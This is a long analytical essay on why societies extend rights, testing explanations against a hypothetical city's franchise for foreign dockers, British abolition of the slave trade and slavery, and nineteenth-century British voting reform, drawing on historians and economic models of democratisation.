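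A later gain is no better as evidence. Public welfare spending rose in the United States and Switzerland after women got the vote, but the notes to *Conquered or Granted?* point out that this doesn't show the men who supported women's suffrage wanted the spending. The cost test therefore has to use what the granting party expected at the time. In the city, the best evidence would be the Harbour Party's private forecasts.

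The dockers could punish a refusal by closing the port. It is harder to establish whether this moved the council, and private papers again help with such questions. On 30 October 1905, for example, with general strikes in Russia's major cities, Tsar Nicholas II signed a promise of civil rights, a parliament and free elections. That morning his only candidate to lead a crackdown had refused the job and threatened to kill himself unless the tsar granted reforms. Two days later Nicholas wrote to his mother, whom he had little reason to mislead about this, that there had been "no other way out", in a letter quoted in Kurzman's *Democracy Denied, 1905-1915*.

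Without a letter like that, the pressure test can mislead, because a strike also gives the councillors information. If they had always thought of the foreigners as visitors with no stake in the city, seeing thousands of them give up three weeks' wages over their future there would be a good reason to reconsider. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, the philosopher Agnes Tam reports a similar argument by fellow philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, that the service of slaves who fought in wars had military value but also undermined the claim that Black people were unfit for freedom.

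Selectivity is perhaps the most useful of the five tests. The contract rule admits the dockers but excludes cleaners who work by the day, although the cleaners pay the same taxes and the mayor's argument applies equally to them. The obvious difference is that the cleaners cannot close the port. Property qualifications for voting can be tested the same way. If legislators required property only as a sign of sound judgement, a woman who owned some in her own name should have qualified, as Condorcet thought.

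But a sponsor may leave a group out to save the bill. Mirabeau did this when he moved to postpone the question of the Jews because he lacked the votes. The councillors may also have honestly believed that day labourers would soon move away. If the council admitted the cleaners two years later, even though they had not gone on strike, the mayor's principle would look much more sincere.

Ten years on, machines have replaced most of the dockers, and the foreigners still have the vote. This is weak evidence that the city came to believe that they should have it, because any party that proposed to disenfranchise them would lose their votes at the next election. *What Helped the Voiceless?* argues that political power is unusually hard to take back. In several of the major cases where the franchise shrank, including the American South after Reconstruction and Hungary in the 1920s, the wider public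 had recently lost its ability to resist through ordinary lawmaking. The essay also suggests that values often change after a group gains its rights, though it describes this as speculative.

The durability test therefore works better for rights that give their holders no means of defending them. If the council had promised the cleaners free legal advice and was still paying for it decades later, that would be stronger evidence of its beliefs than the survival of the vote is. Repeal can also mislead, since the people who repeal a right may not be the ones who believed in it.

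On these facts, the strike explains why the council acted in March, and probably explains the contract rule. It doesn't explain why the council offered the vote when it could have offered higher wages. We probably need the newspaper to explain that.

### Mixed causes

Two explanations compete only if they propose different causes at the same level, as the philosopher Allen Buchanan (2025) points out in the *Introduction* to *Ideology and Revolution*. An immediate cause and an earlier one can both be real, so a verdict like this isn't a compromise between rival theories. In the city, the council would not have voted that year without the strike. The argument determined which group and which right the council considered. Without that argument, the dockers might have got a pay rise instead.

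Power can also make people listen to an argument. In a passage that Tam quotes, Anderson writes that the powerful "won't really listen to reason" until they can no longer routinely enforce their desires. She thinks that unaccountable power distorts moral reasoning and that protest helps to remove this obstacle. This is a problem for the timing and pressure tests, because both would point to the strike as the cause even if the councillors had sincerely changed their minds. The selectivity test would work better, since councillors who had really accepted the argument would have trouble explaining to the cleaners why it didn't apply to them.

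Moral argument can also create pressure. A docker will get the vote if the strike succeeds, whether or not he joins it, so the selfish course is to keep working and let the others lose their wages. If every docker reasoned like this, there would be no strike. Buchanan makes this objection to Marx, who he thinks expected self-interest alone to lead workers to revolution. But people who think they are owed something may never make this calculation, or may make it and strike anyway. In that case the council gives way to pressure, but the pressure exists only because the dockers accepted a moral argument.

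Reputation is the hardest case to classify. Tam argues that the campaign against the British slave trade appealed to national honour, and a government that acts for honour is pursuing an interest. But nobody gains honour by granting a right unless other people already think the right worth granting. The chapter *Moral progress and human rights* (2013) goes further and calls the usual distinction between moral beliefs and interests "facile". That seems right about prestige, but much less so about financial interests, such as those of a shipowner who loses money every day the port stays closed.

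### Why a bad motive does not refute a belief

Suppose the Harbour Party's published minutes show that the mayor took up the taxpayers' argument only to win seats. This would discredit the mayor, but it wouldn't make the argument a fraud, as opponents of the new law will claim. The argument was that taxpayers should have a say and that the foreigners pay taxes, and neither statement depends on her motives. Similarly, an accountant who checks the books in the hope of ruining a colleague may still find that money is missing.

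If the minutes show that the mayor would have endorsed the argument whether it was good or bad, her endorsement gives us no reason to think it good. The same is true of a million people who reached their view in the same way. It is also true of people who opposed extending rights, so a slaveholder's confidence that slaves could not manage freedom is very weak evidence that they couldn't. Once we find that self-interest produced a belief, the fact that people held it no longer supports it. We then have to judge the reasons themselves, which may be excellent.

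Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging a moral change by the process that produced it. If people changed their norms because they corrected a bias, or because they tried a different way of living and learned from it, we have some reason to call the change progress without first assuming that the new norms are better. Deciding who was biased is difficult, because we are tempted to see bias in whoever disagrees with us.

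The proposal works best when the bias affects a prediction. In an example that Tam takes from Anderson's earlier work, Condorcet accepted that human rights ruled out slavery but wanted to end it gradually. He imagined that slaves freed all at once would form mobs and take revenge on their masters, and that the plantation economy would collapse. We can check what freed slaves did without settling whether slavery was wrong. It is harder to think of an observation that would show whether paying taxes entitles anyone to a vote.

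## The abolition of the slave trade and of slavery

In 1787 British ships were carrying about 50,000 captive Africans a year to the Caribbean, where British colonists held half a million people in slavery (Radburn, *History Today*). By the end of 1838 Britain had banned the trade and freed the slaves in its Caribbean colonies, and its navy was chasing other countries' slave ships. The Victorian historian W. H. Lecky counted this campaign among the "three or four perfectly virtuous pages" in the history of nations (quoted in Wyman-McCarthy, 2023, *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*). If he was right, the campaign is probably the best example we have of people extending a right against their own interests.

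### Britain, 1787 to 1838

The campaign began when a small group, most of them Quakers, founded a committee in London in 1787. Thomas Clarkson collected evidence for it, and William Wilberforce put its case in Parliament. The committee asked for an end to the slave trade, not to slavery. Its members expected that planters who couldn't buy new slaves would have to treat their existing slaves better, and that slavery itself would then decline.

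Supporters of abolition sent Parliament 102 petitions in 1788, with more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791 and 1792 they sent 519 more, with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men (Kaufmann and Pape 1999, *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*). The Commons passed a bill in 1792, but the Lords shelved it. War with revolutionary France then made most reforms look dangerous, especially abolition after the French abolished slavery in 1794. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807.

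The 1807 Act gave no new rights to people already enslaved in the colonies, and planters did not start treating them better. In 1823 the abolitionists began a second campaign, for emancipation. In 1833 they delivered more than 5,000 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of people who could vote. One petition, signed by 187,000 women, was nearly half a mile long.

Parliament's 1833 Act gave slave owners £20 million, or about £25 for each of the nearly 800,000 people freed, and gave the freed people nothing. Most abolitionists opposed the payment because they thought nobody could rightfully own a person. Working-class radicals objected to paying rich planters out of their own taxes. But owners saw emancipation as confiscation, as Brown explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, and members of Parliament, who mostly came from the upper classes, did not want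 to set a precedent for taking property without paying for it.

Freed people were also bound to work for their former owners as "apprentices" for five to seven years, supposedly because they weren't ready for freedom. They had gained one item in Kurki's bundle, protection from being owned, but not the freedom to choose an employer. Owners treated them no better than before. Petitioners in a new campaign complained that slavery continued even though the country had paid its £20 million, and the government ended apprenticeship in August 1838.

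### Did slavery stop paying?

The best-known challenge to Lecky's view is *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), by the Trinidadian historian Eric Williams. Brandon (2017) points out in *From Williams's Thesis to Williams Thesis* that the book contains several theses. One is that profits from slavery helped to pay for Britain's Industrial Revolution. Another is that Britain ended slavery because the sugar colonies were no longer worth much to it. Either could be true without the other, and only the second explains how the slaves got their freedom.

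Williams dated the colonies' decline from American independence. Planters in the older islands had exhausted the soil and run up debts. They stayed in business because tariffs protected their sugar in the British market, but they grew more than that market could absorb. British manufacturers wanted free trade and came to see the planters' monopoly as a nuisance. He argued that banning the slave trade would limit production and that freeing the slaves would help end the monopoly. "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition," Williams wrote, and he gave the same explanation for emancipation in 1833. His evidence included Jamaica, where planters abandoned 65 estates between 1799 and 1807 and lost 32 more to creditors, who were suing over another 115.

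The American historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977), a title that means roughly "economic suicide". According to the historian David Brion Davis, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1988, Drescher used the same kind of overseas trade statistics as Williams to show that Britain's trade with its West Indian colonies grew sharply between the early 1780s and the end of the century. Kaufmann and Pape, drawing partly on Drescher, report that these colonies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in 1803–07, just when Parliament acted. British ships carried a rising share of the slaves transported, 52 percent between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced a rising share of the world's sugar, 55 percent in 1805–06.

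The decline came after the ban. Over the next 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while rival slave economies more than tripled theirs. So Williams seems to have largely reversed cause and effect, at least for 1807.

The two sets of figures are less contradictory than they look, because individual planters can go bankrupt while their industry grows. Davis suggested that people at the time based their picture of the West Indies more on older colonies such as Barbados than on the rich new land in Trinidad and Guiana. There was also a real slump in 1805–07. *Slavery and British Industrialisation*, an essay on the debate, treats it as the one exception to a prosperous period, and cites the historian David Ryden's view that it significantly affected the politics of abolition. The slump may help to explain the date of abolition, but it explains a permanent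 ban less well, since a government that only wanted less sugar could have suspended the trade for a few years.

Most specialists now reject the decline thesis. Kaufmann and Pape call it discredited, although Drescher (2011), in *Antislavery Debates*, names Ryden and Selwyn Carrington as dissenters. Walvin thinks Williams's account overlooks profound cultural changes, but he still describes the economic explanation as this century's general consensus. His description probably fits the general public better than people who study the subject.

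The doctoral dissertation that Williams defended at Oxford in 1938 has withstood criticism better than his book, and Brandon shows that its argument was more careful. Williams allowed that humanitarian ideals played some part, but argued that economic conditions determined how much influence they could have. Abolitionists called the trade "impolitic" as well as wrong because they had to persuade people who thought mainly about money. None of this depends on the colonies having been in decline.

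Davis thought another part of Williams's argument survived in the work of the economic historian David Eltis, who agreed with Drescher that slavery was still profitable. For much of the eighteenth century, British employers relied on low wages and harsh vagrancy laws to make poor people work, and a few respectable writers even proposed enslaving beggars. Later, as workers came to want goods such as sugar, tobacco and cotton cloth, employers found that paying them got more work done. Forced labour began to look unnecessary as well as cruel, even though it was still profitable on the plantations, where slaves grew the crops for those goods. If this is right, capitalism helped to end slavery by changing what people believed about work rather than by making slavery unprofitable.

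### What the campaign cost

After 1807 Britain also tried to stop other countries' slave trades, which is even harder to explain by profit. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the whole effort cost Britain an average of 1.78 percent of its national income each year from 1808 to 1867. They list eight kinds of loss:

| Source of loss | Yearly average, percent of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |
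| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Total given by Kaufmann and Pape | 1.78 |

The eight items add up to 1.95. This differs from Kaufmann and Pape's total by exactly the entry for exports to West Africa, which they may have left out to avoid counting the same goods twice.

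Compensation and the cost of suppression make up only 0.14 percent. Most of the rest depends on how much business Britain would have done if it had kept trading in slaves. Merchants who gave up the trade presumably found other uses for their ships and money, so the estimate is too high if it counts all the lost trade as lost income. But even a third of the estimate would be more than twice the 0.23 percent of national product that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 British people also died, mainly from disease.

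Britain's naval campaign against the slave trade achieved fairly little for a long time. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that at its peak, around 1850, the campaign used over 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed 150,000 or so people. But slavers could often escape them by changing flags, and they still shipped about half a million Africans across the Atlantic per decade. The big change came in 1850, when British warships entered Brazil's harbours and burned slave ships. Brazil, then the largest remaining market, began to enforce a ban on the trade a few months later.

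Radburn points out that the campaign also gave Britain a pretext to police the seas and to attack African rulers who refused to sign antislavery treaties. Kaufmann and Pape argue, however, that the naval bases Britain acquired in West Africa had almost no other value until the 1880s, and that nobody could have foreseen this later value in 1807. They also consider whether Britain wanted to deprive its rivals of slaves, but by the late 1830s the West Indian planters were almost the only people in the British Empire who would have gained much from this, and they had lost their influence. Such benefits may have made the campaign easier to continue, but they were too small or came too late to explain it.

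### Chapels and coalitions

Kaufmann and Pape's explanation is that a religious minority cared intensely about slavery and that the main political parties needed its goodwill. Most of the antislavery movement's core supporters were Dissenters, meaning Protestants who worshipped outside the Church of England, such as Baptists, Quakers and Methodists.

By the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons thought that slavery violated a basic right to liberty, but they did nothing about it. On this account, the Dissenters acted because they saw slavery as part of a corruption that also affected them. The established Church barred them from universities and many public offices. Its clergy in the colonies sided with the planters, who persecuted Dissenting missionaries for making slaves less willing to accept slavery. Many Dissenters and some Anglican abolitionists also believed that God punished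 whole nations for their sins. In 1807 James Stephen, one of these Anglicans, told his readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the reason God was angry with Britain.

Before 1807 Wilberforce could count on only about thirty committed votes in the Commons, roughly as many as the planters had, so he needed the support of one of the larger groups. In January 1806 the prime minister, William Pitt, died, and a coalition that included several long-standing supporters of abolition took office. Many conservatives were willing to go along because they needed to show some response to public opinion, and ending the slave trade threatened them less than giving more people the vote would have. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of bargain a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, each side votes for the other's bills, but the abolitionists agreed on little except slavery and could not offer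 votes on other issues. The politicians got only respectability in return.

The Reform Act of 1832 had given many Dissenters the vote, and by 1833 they made up about 21 percent of the electorate. Between 140 and 200 candidates who had pledged to support emancipation won seats. For the next two decades the gap between the main parties was smaller than the Dissenters' share of the vote, so no government could safely ignore them.

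This account convincingly explains how a minority's convictions became law, but not why opposing slavery appealed to so many people who weren't Dissenters or why the campaign began in the 1780s.

### Why antislavery brought prestige

Brown thinks the American Revolution answers both questions. Until then, he argues, a "conspiracy of silence" about slavery had suited everyone in the British Empire except the slaves. When Britain and its colonies quarrelled, each side tried to discredit the other. Americans blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British asked how slave owners could complain about tyranny. Neither side did much for the slaves, but both had now said publicly that slavery was shameful.

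After Britain lost the American War of Independence, some members of its elite wondered what was wrong with their empire, and a few concluded that it was slavery. Opposing the slave trade became a way for people to show their own virtue, or that of their town or nation. It also required little sacrifice, because the slaves were across the ocean and a man in Nottingham could sign a petition without having to free anybody. Antislavery was far more divisive in America, where slave owners and their opponents lived in the same country.

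Abolitionists wanted different things from the cause. Evangelicals hoped to make piety fashionable, Quakers wanted to reinforce what set them apart, and Clarkson wanted to make a name for himself. Brown doesn't think this made them insincere. He names only one person he studied, the American Quaker Anthony Benezet, to whom no other purpose mattered as much as abolition. He also notes that the abolitionists never really asked enslaved people what they wanted.

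Prestige explains the mass petitions better than it explains sixty years of expense, but it still had some effect later. In 1850, some members of Parliament tried to withdraw the African patrols and failed, partly because opponents argued that giving up would damage Britain's reputation.

### What the enslaved did

The slaves of Saint-Domingue had won their war and founded Haiti by 1804, three years before Britain banned the slave trade, let alone slavery itself. Brown told 80,000 Hours that their revolution set a kind of standard for judging every other slave rebellion in the Americas, because they overthrew the richest slave colony there.

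The Haitian Revolution had a mixed effect on British abolition. In the 1790s it helped opponents associate antislavery with violence and revolution. It also removed British planters' largest competitor, which made their slaves more valuable. After Napoleon restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802, British abolitionists could present their cause as patriotic.

Later revolts in the British colonies helped the abolitionists more directly. The historian Gelien Matthews, in the same forum as Walvin and Radburn, lists revolts in Barbados in 1816, Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831–32. Abolitionists cited them as proof that slavery could not last peacefully. Thomas Fowell Buxton had already told the Commons in May 1823, three months before the Demerara revolt, that the only security lay in justice towards the slaves. The debate in London also influenced the Demerara revolt, because slaves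 there had heard that people in London were discussing their treatment and believed that the planters were hiding a grant of freedom from them.

The Jamaican revolt began just after Christmas 1831, when slaves refused to go back to work without wages. Planter militias responded by killing hundreds of Black people, burning Baptist and Methodist chapels, and trying to court-martial two missionaries. British Dissenters were about to gain a large share of the vote, and few things were more likely to make them use it against the planters. Drescher adds that the leaders in Demerara and Jamaica tried to limit violence and to negotiate, which strengthened their supporters in Britain.

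Parliament passed the 1833 Act less than two years after the Jamaican revolt, when members had reason to think that keeping slavery would mean further wars. But revolts alone can't explain emancipation, since the earlier Barbados revolt had not produced it. The Jamaican revolt and the new electorate probably each made the other more effective.

Anderson holds that protest can correct the moral reasoning of the powerful. If so, the enslaved had a further role. In her abstract for *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) treats the societies that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments. She thinks such experiments are more likely to correct biases when everyone affected takes part. Freed people disputed the terms of their work, which shaped how others understood freedom.

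This fits the British case to a limited extent. Most Britons did not need a revolt to see that slavery was wrong, but many abolitionists expected freed people to become obedient workers on the same plantations. Davis reports that the British learned "with considerable dismay" that free workers would not accept plantation discipline. The belief that freed people corrected was therefore mostly about freedom. It's less clear that enslaved people's resistance convinced the British public to oppose slavery, since the mass petitions began decades before the revolts of 1823 and 1831.

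### The United States and Brazil

American abolitionists could not follow the British route. Ending slavery nationwide by law would have required a constitutional amendment. Three-quarters of the states had to agree to an amendment, and in 1860 slavery was legal in 15 of the 33. American slave owners also had far more wealth and political power than the West Indian planters. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that only war could have defeated them.

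The war began in 1861 over secession. President Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation of January 1863 applied only to areas in rebellion and left people enslaved in the slave states that had stayed loyal. Any moral argument against slavery applied to both groups, so this limit is strong evidence of a military motive, and Lincoln justified the proclamation as a war measure. About 180,000 Black soldiers then served in the Union army. But in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment also ended slavery in the loyal states, where there was no rebellion to weaken. And the first southern states had seceded because a party opposed to the spread of slavery had won the presidency. Moral argument therefore helped to cause the war, even if the army freed most of the people who had been enslaved.

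Brazil was the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery. Deaths among its slaves outnumbered births, so the slave population depended on imports and shrank once the trade ended. An 1871 law freed children born to enslaved mothers, subject to years of service. In 1887 about 700,000 people were still enslaved, roughly half as many as fifteen years earlier. Slaves then began to leave the plantations of São Paulo in large numbers, and army officers asked to be excused from hunting them down. The Brazilian parliament abolished slavery in May 1888 without compensating the owners.

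Brazilian slave owners were in a much weaker position than British owners in 1833 because the people they enslaved were already leaving. Williams's idea that abolition finished off a declining institution therefore fits Brazil better than Britain. But slavery in Brazil declined largely because of these departures and because the British had cut off the supply of slaves, not because coffee had stopped making money.

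### Could slavery have survived?

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition might never have happened. He relied heavily on Brown, but Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown emphasises the unusual circumstances after the American war, while MacAskill emphasises what a few activists chose to do in them.

Those who doubt that abolition was inevitable begin from the fact that slavery was profitable and very old. Brown knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided to give it up. People questioned slavery in many times and places, but according to 80,000 Hours, a lasting movement to abolish it arose only once. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several such movements, so that another could succeed if one failed. MacAskill adds that people can live with moral inconsistencies for a very long time. He also notes that Nazi Germany and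 the Soviet Union each forced millions of people to work in the twentieth century.

The argument that abolition was unlikely because only one movement arose is weaker than it looks. Once Britain had begun to spread abolition by treaty and naval force, no other country could start an independent movement, so the period after 1787 provides little evidence. The thousands of years before provide better evidence. But Drescher thinks that British antislavery depended on widespread literacy and a habit of political activism, and few earlier societies had either. Perhaps a movement was unlikely before these conditions existed and quite likely afterwards.

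Counting only organised moral campaigns also leaves out the slaves' own role in abolition. Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, but Haiti did. Kaufmann and Pape think that France's final abolition in 1848 owed little to British pressure and came from that year's revolution.

Brown thinks that an antislavery movement was unlikely to emerge, but that once it existed, some legal attack on slavery became far more likely. This is a more moderate position than the view that abolition depended entirely on a few people. He says Massachusetts might well have banned slaveholding on its own even without the Revolution, though he also insists that nobody can know how history would have gone otherwise. The evidence seems good enough to show that abolition could have come several decades later or with more bloodshed. The claim that slavery might still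 be legal and widespread today is much more speculative.

### The five tests

The timing suggests that politics decided when Parliament acted. When it abolished the slave trade in 1807, abolitionists had been making the same arguments for twenty years, but the government was new. When it passed the act abolishing slavery in 1833, the electorate had just been reformed and the Jamaican revolt was recent. The start of the campaign in the 1780s seems different, because Britain's defeat in the American war had made more people willing to listen to an old argument.

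The cost test gives different results for different groups. Abolitionist leaders usually played down the expense, but their opponents publicised it, so the public had been warned. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they said they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1806 Liverpool, the main slaving port, replaced a well-known defender of the trade with an abolitionist MP. These actions are strong evidence of conviction. The politicians, however, expected to gain votes or respectability, even if the country lost money. Those who feared God's punishment are harder to classify, since they thought keeping slavery would bring greater losses than ending it.

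The power of those demanding change seems to explain the abolition of slavery in 1833 better than the abolition of the slave trade in 1807. By 1833, slaves in Jamaica had shown that refusing emancipation would be dangerous, and Dissenters could vote against politicians who opposed it. In 1807, abolitionists had little means of pressure beyond petitions, since most of the people who signed them couldn't vote.

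Parliament did not apply the moral argument against slavery consistently. The 1833 Act excluded the territories of the East India Company, although the same argument applied there. British mills kept buying cotton picked by American slaves. In 1846 Parliament gave up the tariff that favoured sugar from its own colonies, which let British consumers buy cheap sugar from Cuba and Brazil and increased the demand for slaves in both places. Most committed abolitionists had fought this change, and had helped to bring down a government over it five years earlier, so they were mostly not responsible for the inconsistency.

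Abolition lasted, which is the best evidence that the change in belief went beyond the abolitionists. The freed people had few votes to defend their freedom with, and many plantations were losing money without them. France had restored slavery in 1802, but Britain never did. Instead it let planters bring in indentured workers from India, which suggests that by then even people who wanted cheap, obedient labour accepted that they could no longer get it by owning people.

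## Votes for men without property

The Parliament that voted to free the slaves in 1833 was the first elected under Britain's new electoral rules. Until 1832, at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. Old Sarum, a borough with eleven inhabitants, sent two members to the House of Commons, while Manchester and Birmingham sent none. Three Reform Acts widened the electorate over the next half-century, and in 1918 nearly every man got the vote.

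| Act | Main groups of men who gained the vote | Size of the electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Householders in towns with property worth £10 a year; £50 tenants in the counties | From 344,000–450,000 to 620,000–800,000 (England) |
| 1867 | Most householders in towns | From 1.4 million to 2.52 million |
| 1884 | Householders in the counties | Roughly doubled |

Many of the men who passed these Acts expected to regret sharing their power. Lord Elcho, a leading Liberal opponent of reform in the 1860s, thought democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich". Taxes did rise, from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927, though the First World War contributed a lot to the increase. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson, who report both the remark and the figures in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), argue that elites shared power because they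 feared a revolution and had no less damaging way to prevent one.

### Why the rich could not just pay

A government that fears revolution can always hand out money, so it isn't obvious why it should also have to give up power. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. The poor usually cannot revolt because they have no way to organise. Occasionally an event such as a slump or a lost war lets them act together, and if they revolt then, they win. A revolution destroys part of the economy, so the poor will accept a good enough offer instead. The elite would lose everything in a revolution, so it will make such an offer if it can.

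The elite can pay the poor not to revolt, but once the threat of revolt has passed, it has no reason to keep paying. The poor know this, so a promise of money in later years is not credible. The vote is different because it gives the majority a lasting legal power to set taxes, even when they can no longer revolt.

Suppose each poor person earns 40 a period, the elite can transfer at most 20 to each of them, and a revolution would give each of them 50 a period forever. The poor have a discount factor of 0.9, so they value 10 next period as much as 9 now. A steady income forever is then worth ten times its amount per period, so the revolution is worth 500 to each poor person.

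Suppose the elite pays the 20 only when revolt threatens, and the chance of a threat in any later period is q. Starting from a period with a threat, a poor person's own earnings are worth 400 and the immediate transfer adds 20. Each later period brings an expected transfer of 20q. The later periods together count for nine times as much as the present one, so they add 180q, for a total of 420 + 180q.

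| What the poor get | Value to each of them |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond their earnings | 400 |
| Transfers under threat, q = 0.2 | 456 |
| Revolution | 500 |
| Transfers under threat, q = 0.6 | 528 |
| The vote, and so a transfer of 20 every period | 600 |

If revolt threatens in one period out of five, the poor will revolt even if offered the money, so the elite has to give them the vote. If it threatens in three periods out of five, the elite can prevent revolt and keep its power by paying about 15.6, less than the full 20.

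### When a greater threat wins less

The poor are therefore more likely to get the vote if they can rarely threaten revolt. If they could threaten it in every period, the transfers would never stop. The transfers would be worth 600, the same as the vote, so the poor would have no reason to insist on voting.

This result is odd because we would expect the best-organised workers to win the most. Acemoglu and Robinson think it explains why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state before it got democracy. But Germany is an awkward example, because every German man over 25 could vote after 1870. The parliament he voted for could not appoint ministers, so the elite had granted the vote without the control over policy that is supposed to come with it.

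Russia offers a better test. In 1864 the tsar's government created elected district assemblies called zemstvos, which could tax and spend, and gave peasants a different share of the seats in each district. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2017), by Paul Castañeda Dower and three colleagues, compared these shares with earlier peasant unrest. Peasants got fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often, as the model implies.

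The four then tested the model's reason for this result. If representation works as a promise of future benefits, peasants' ability to rebel should have mattered most in districts that had no assembly to provide those benefits. They looked at rural school building and found the opposite. Broadstreet's *A Bit More about Theory in Historical Political Economy*, in which one of the four discusses the work, suggests a simpler explanation, that officials feared giving rebels a share in government. So the odd result may hold in Russia, but probably not for the reason Acemoglu and Robinson give.

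The original proof also contained a mistake, which Acemoglu and Robinson corrected in a 2017 note. They had concluded that the elite would always grant the vote at the first threat if transfers were not enough, which in the example means whenever q is below 0.44. But when a threat arises in one period out of five, as before, the poor may accept a transfer and wait. If they expect to get the vote the next time they are dangerous, taking 20 now and waiting is worth about 549 to them, which is more than a revolution is worth. The elite can therefore prevent a revolt for now by paying them. If it always does so, however, the poor will stop expecting the vote, waiting will be worth only 456, and they will revolt.

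Neither policy is stable, so the elite has to be unpredictable. Acemoglu (2026) gives the corrected result in *Lectures 8 and 9. Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*. In a middle range of q, the elite grants the vote only sometimes, and revolutions can happen. In the example, this range is about 0.07 to 0.44, and when q is 0.2 the elite would grant the vote in response to roughly one threat in four. The main idea, that the vote is valuable because it outlasts the threat, still holds. But the model no longer implies that an elite facing an occasional threat will reliably give way, so a riot that won nothing is weaker evidence against it.

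Governments can also use force. In a version of the model that Acemoglu teaches, the elite compares what it would lose through repression with what it would lose under democracy. The poor have little to gain from revolt in a fairly equal society, while in an extremely unequal one the rich would lose so much under democracy that they prefer to fight. The elite therefore extends the vote when inequality is between these two levels.

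### The Swing riots and the Act of 1832

British politicians used repression and reform together. In August 1830 farm labourers near Sevenoaks in Kent began rioting over their wages and working conditions. These Swing riots spread through much of the English countryside over the next few months. In November Earl Grey formed the first government in more than 25 years that favoured parliamentary reform. His party, the Whigs, put down the riots with the tacit support of the opposition Tories and brought in a Reform Bill. The Commons passed it on 22 March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. Grey knew that a one-vote majority wouldn't be enough to get it through the House of Lords, so he asked the king for an election. The campaign was effectively a referendum on the bill, and the Whigs won easily.

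Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, asked whether the riots changed the result. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many occurred within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then compared the share of each constituency's seats that reformers won in 1831 with the share in 1830, before most of the riots. On their simplest estimate, the riots account for about half of the reformers' gains.

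Riots might have broken out mainly in places that were already turning towards reform. To allow for this, Aidt and Franck used travel time from Sevenoaks, which partly predicts how many riots a place had because the riots spread along the roads from there. Estimates based on travel time were two to five times as large as the simple one, enough to account for all of the gains. They also found that the riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which the riots could not have caused. This is good evidence that fear changed votes. The frightened people were mostly tenant farmers and townspeople who could already vote.

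In an earlier version of the study, Aidt and Franck also looked at how members of Parliament voted on 22 March. After allowing for each member's party, personal circumstances and constituency, they found that nearby riots made no difference to how members voted, but peaceful demonstrations, political meetings and petitions did. Reformers won by one vote, so even a small effect could have been decisive. A member's vote doesn't show whether a petition persuaded him that reform was right or only warned him that he could lose his seat, but either motive is different from fear of a revolution.

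Public pressure again helped the bill in its final stage. The Lords rejected a second version in October 1831, and Grey resigned the following May when the king would not help him get a third version through the Lords. Protests and riots followed in the industrial towns of the Midlands and the North, some supported by middle-class political unions. The king then agreed to appoint as many new lords as were needed to pass the bill, and the Lords stopped blocking it.

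The labourers whose riots had helped to elect the reformers got nothing from the Act. This is a serious difficulty for the model, in which the elite gives the vote to people who threaten revolution, as a guarantee that it will keep paying them. The £10 householders who did get the vote had not taken part in the riots. One could answer that the householders might have led a revolution if Parliament had refused them the vote, and that the labourers were much less dangerous without their leadership.

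Some working-class radicals at the time thought the elite was buying allies against the poor, with no intention of committing itself to pay the poor anything. *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne 2024) reproduces an attack on the Reform Bill that the *Poor Man's Guardian* printed in November 1831. The writer imagined a rich man who owes a sovereign each to twenty men and could easily pay them all. Instead he pays only five, who represent the middle class. These five need the money least and are the strongest and most influential, and he asks them to keep the other fifteen away from him.

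Osborne mainly discusses Grey's famous remark that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity for revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson quote this as an admission that he feared an uprising. Osborne shows that Grey said it in November 1830, in his first speech as prime minister, and not when the government introduced the bill, as they claim. Osborne also argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a complete change of the electoral system, including votes for all men, which he hoped a modest reform would make unnecessary. This is plausible, but Grey was speaking during the Swing riots, and the same passage warns of "sudden change and violent disturbance", so he may well have meant both an uprising and a complete change of the electoral system.

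Grey and the other Whig leaders had wanted a limited reform long before the riots, partly because they believed in it and partly because they expected respectable property owners to support aristocratic Whig governments. The riots gave them the majority they needed to pass it.

### Revolutions in other countries

A single Act can't show that fear of revolution was a general cause. Aidt and Jensen studied Europe from 1820 to 1938, reasoning that a government would judge its own danger partly by what was happening nearby. They gave more weight to events in countries that were geographically or linguistically close. One more revolutionary event was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 percent higher odds of a major voting reform. If the odds in a given year would otherwise have been 1 to 20, the chance of reform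 would rise from just under 5 percent to about 8 percent.

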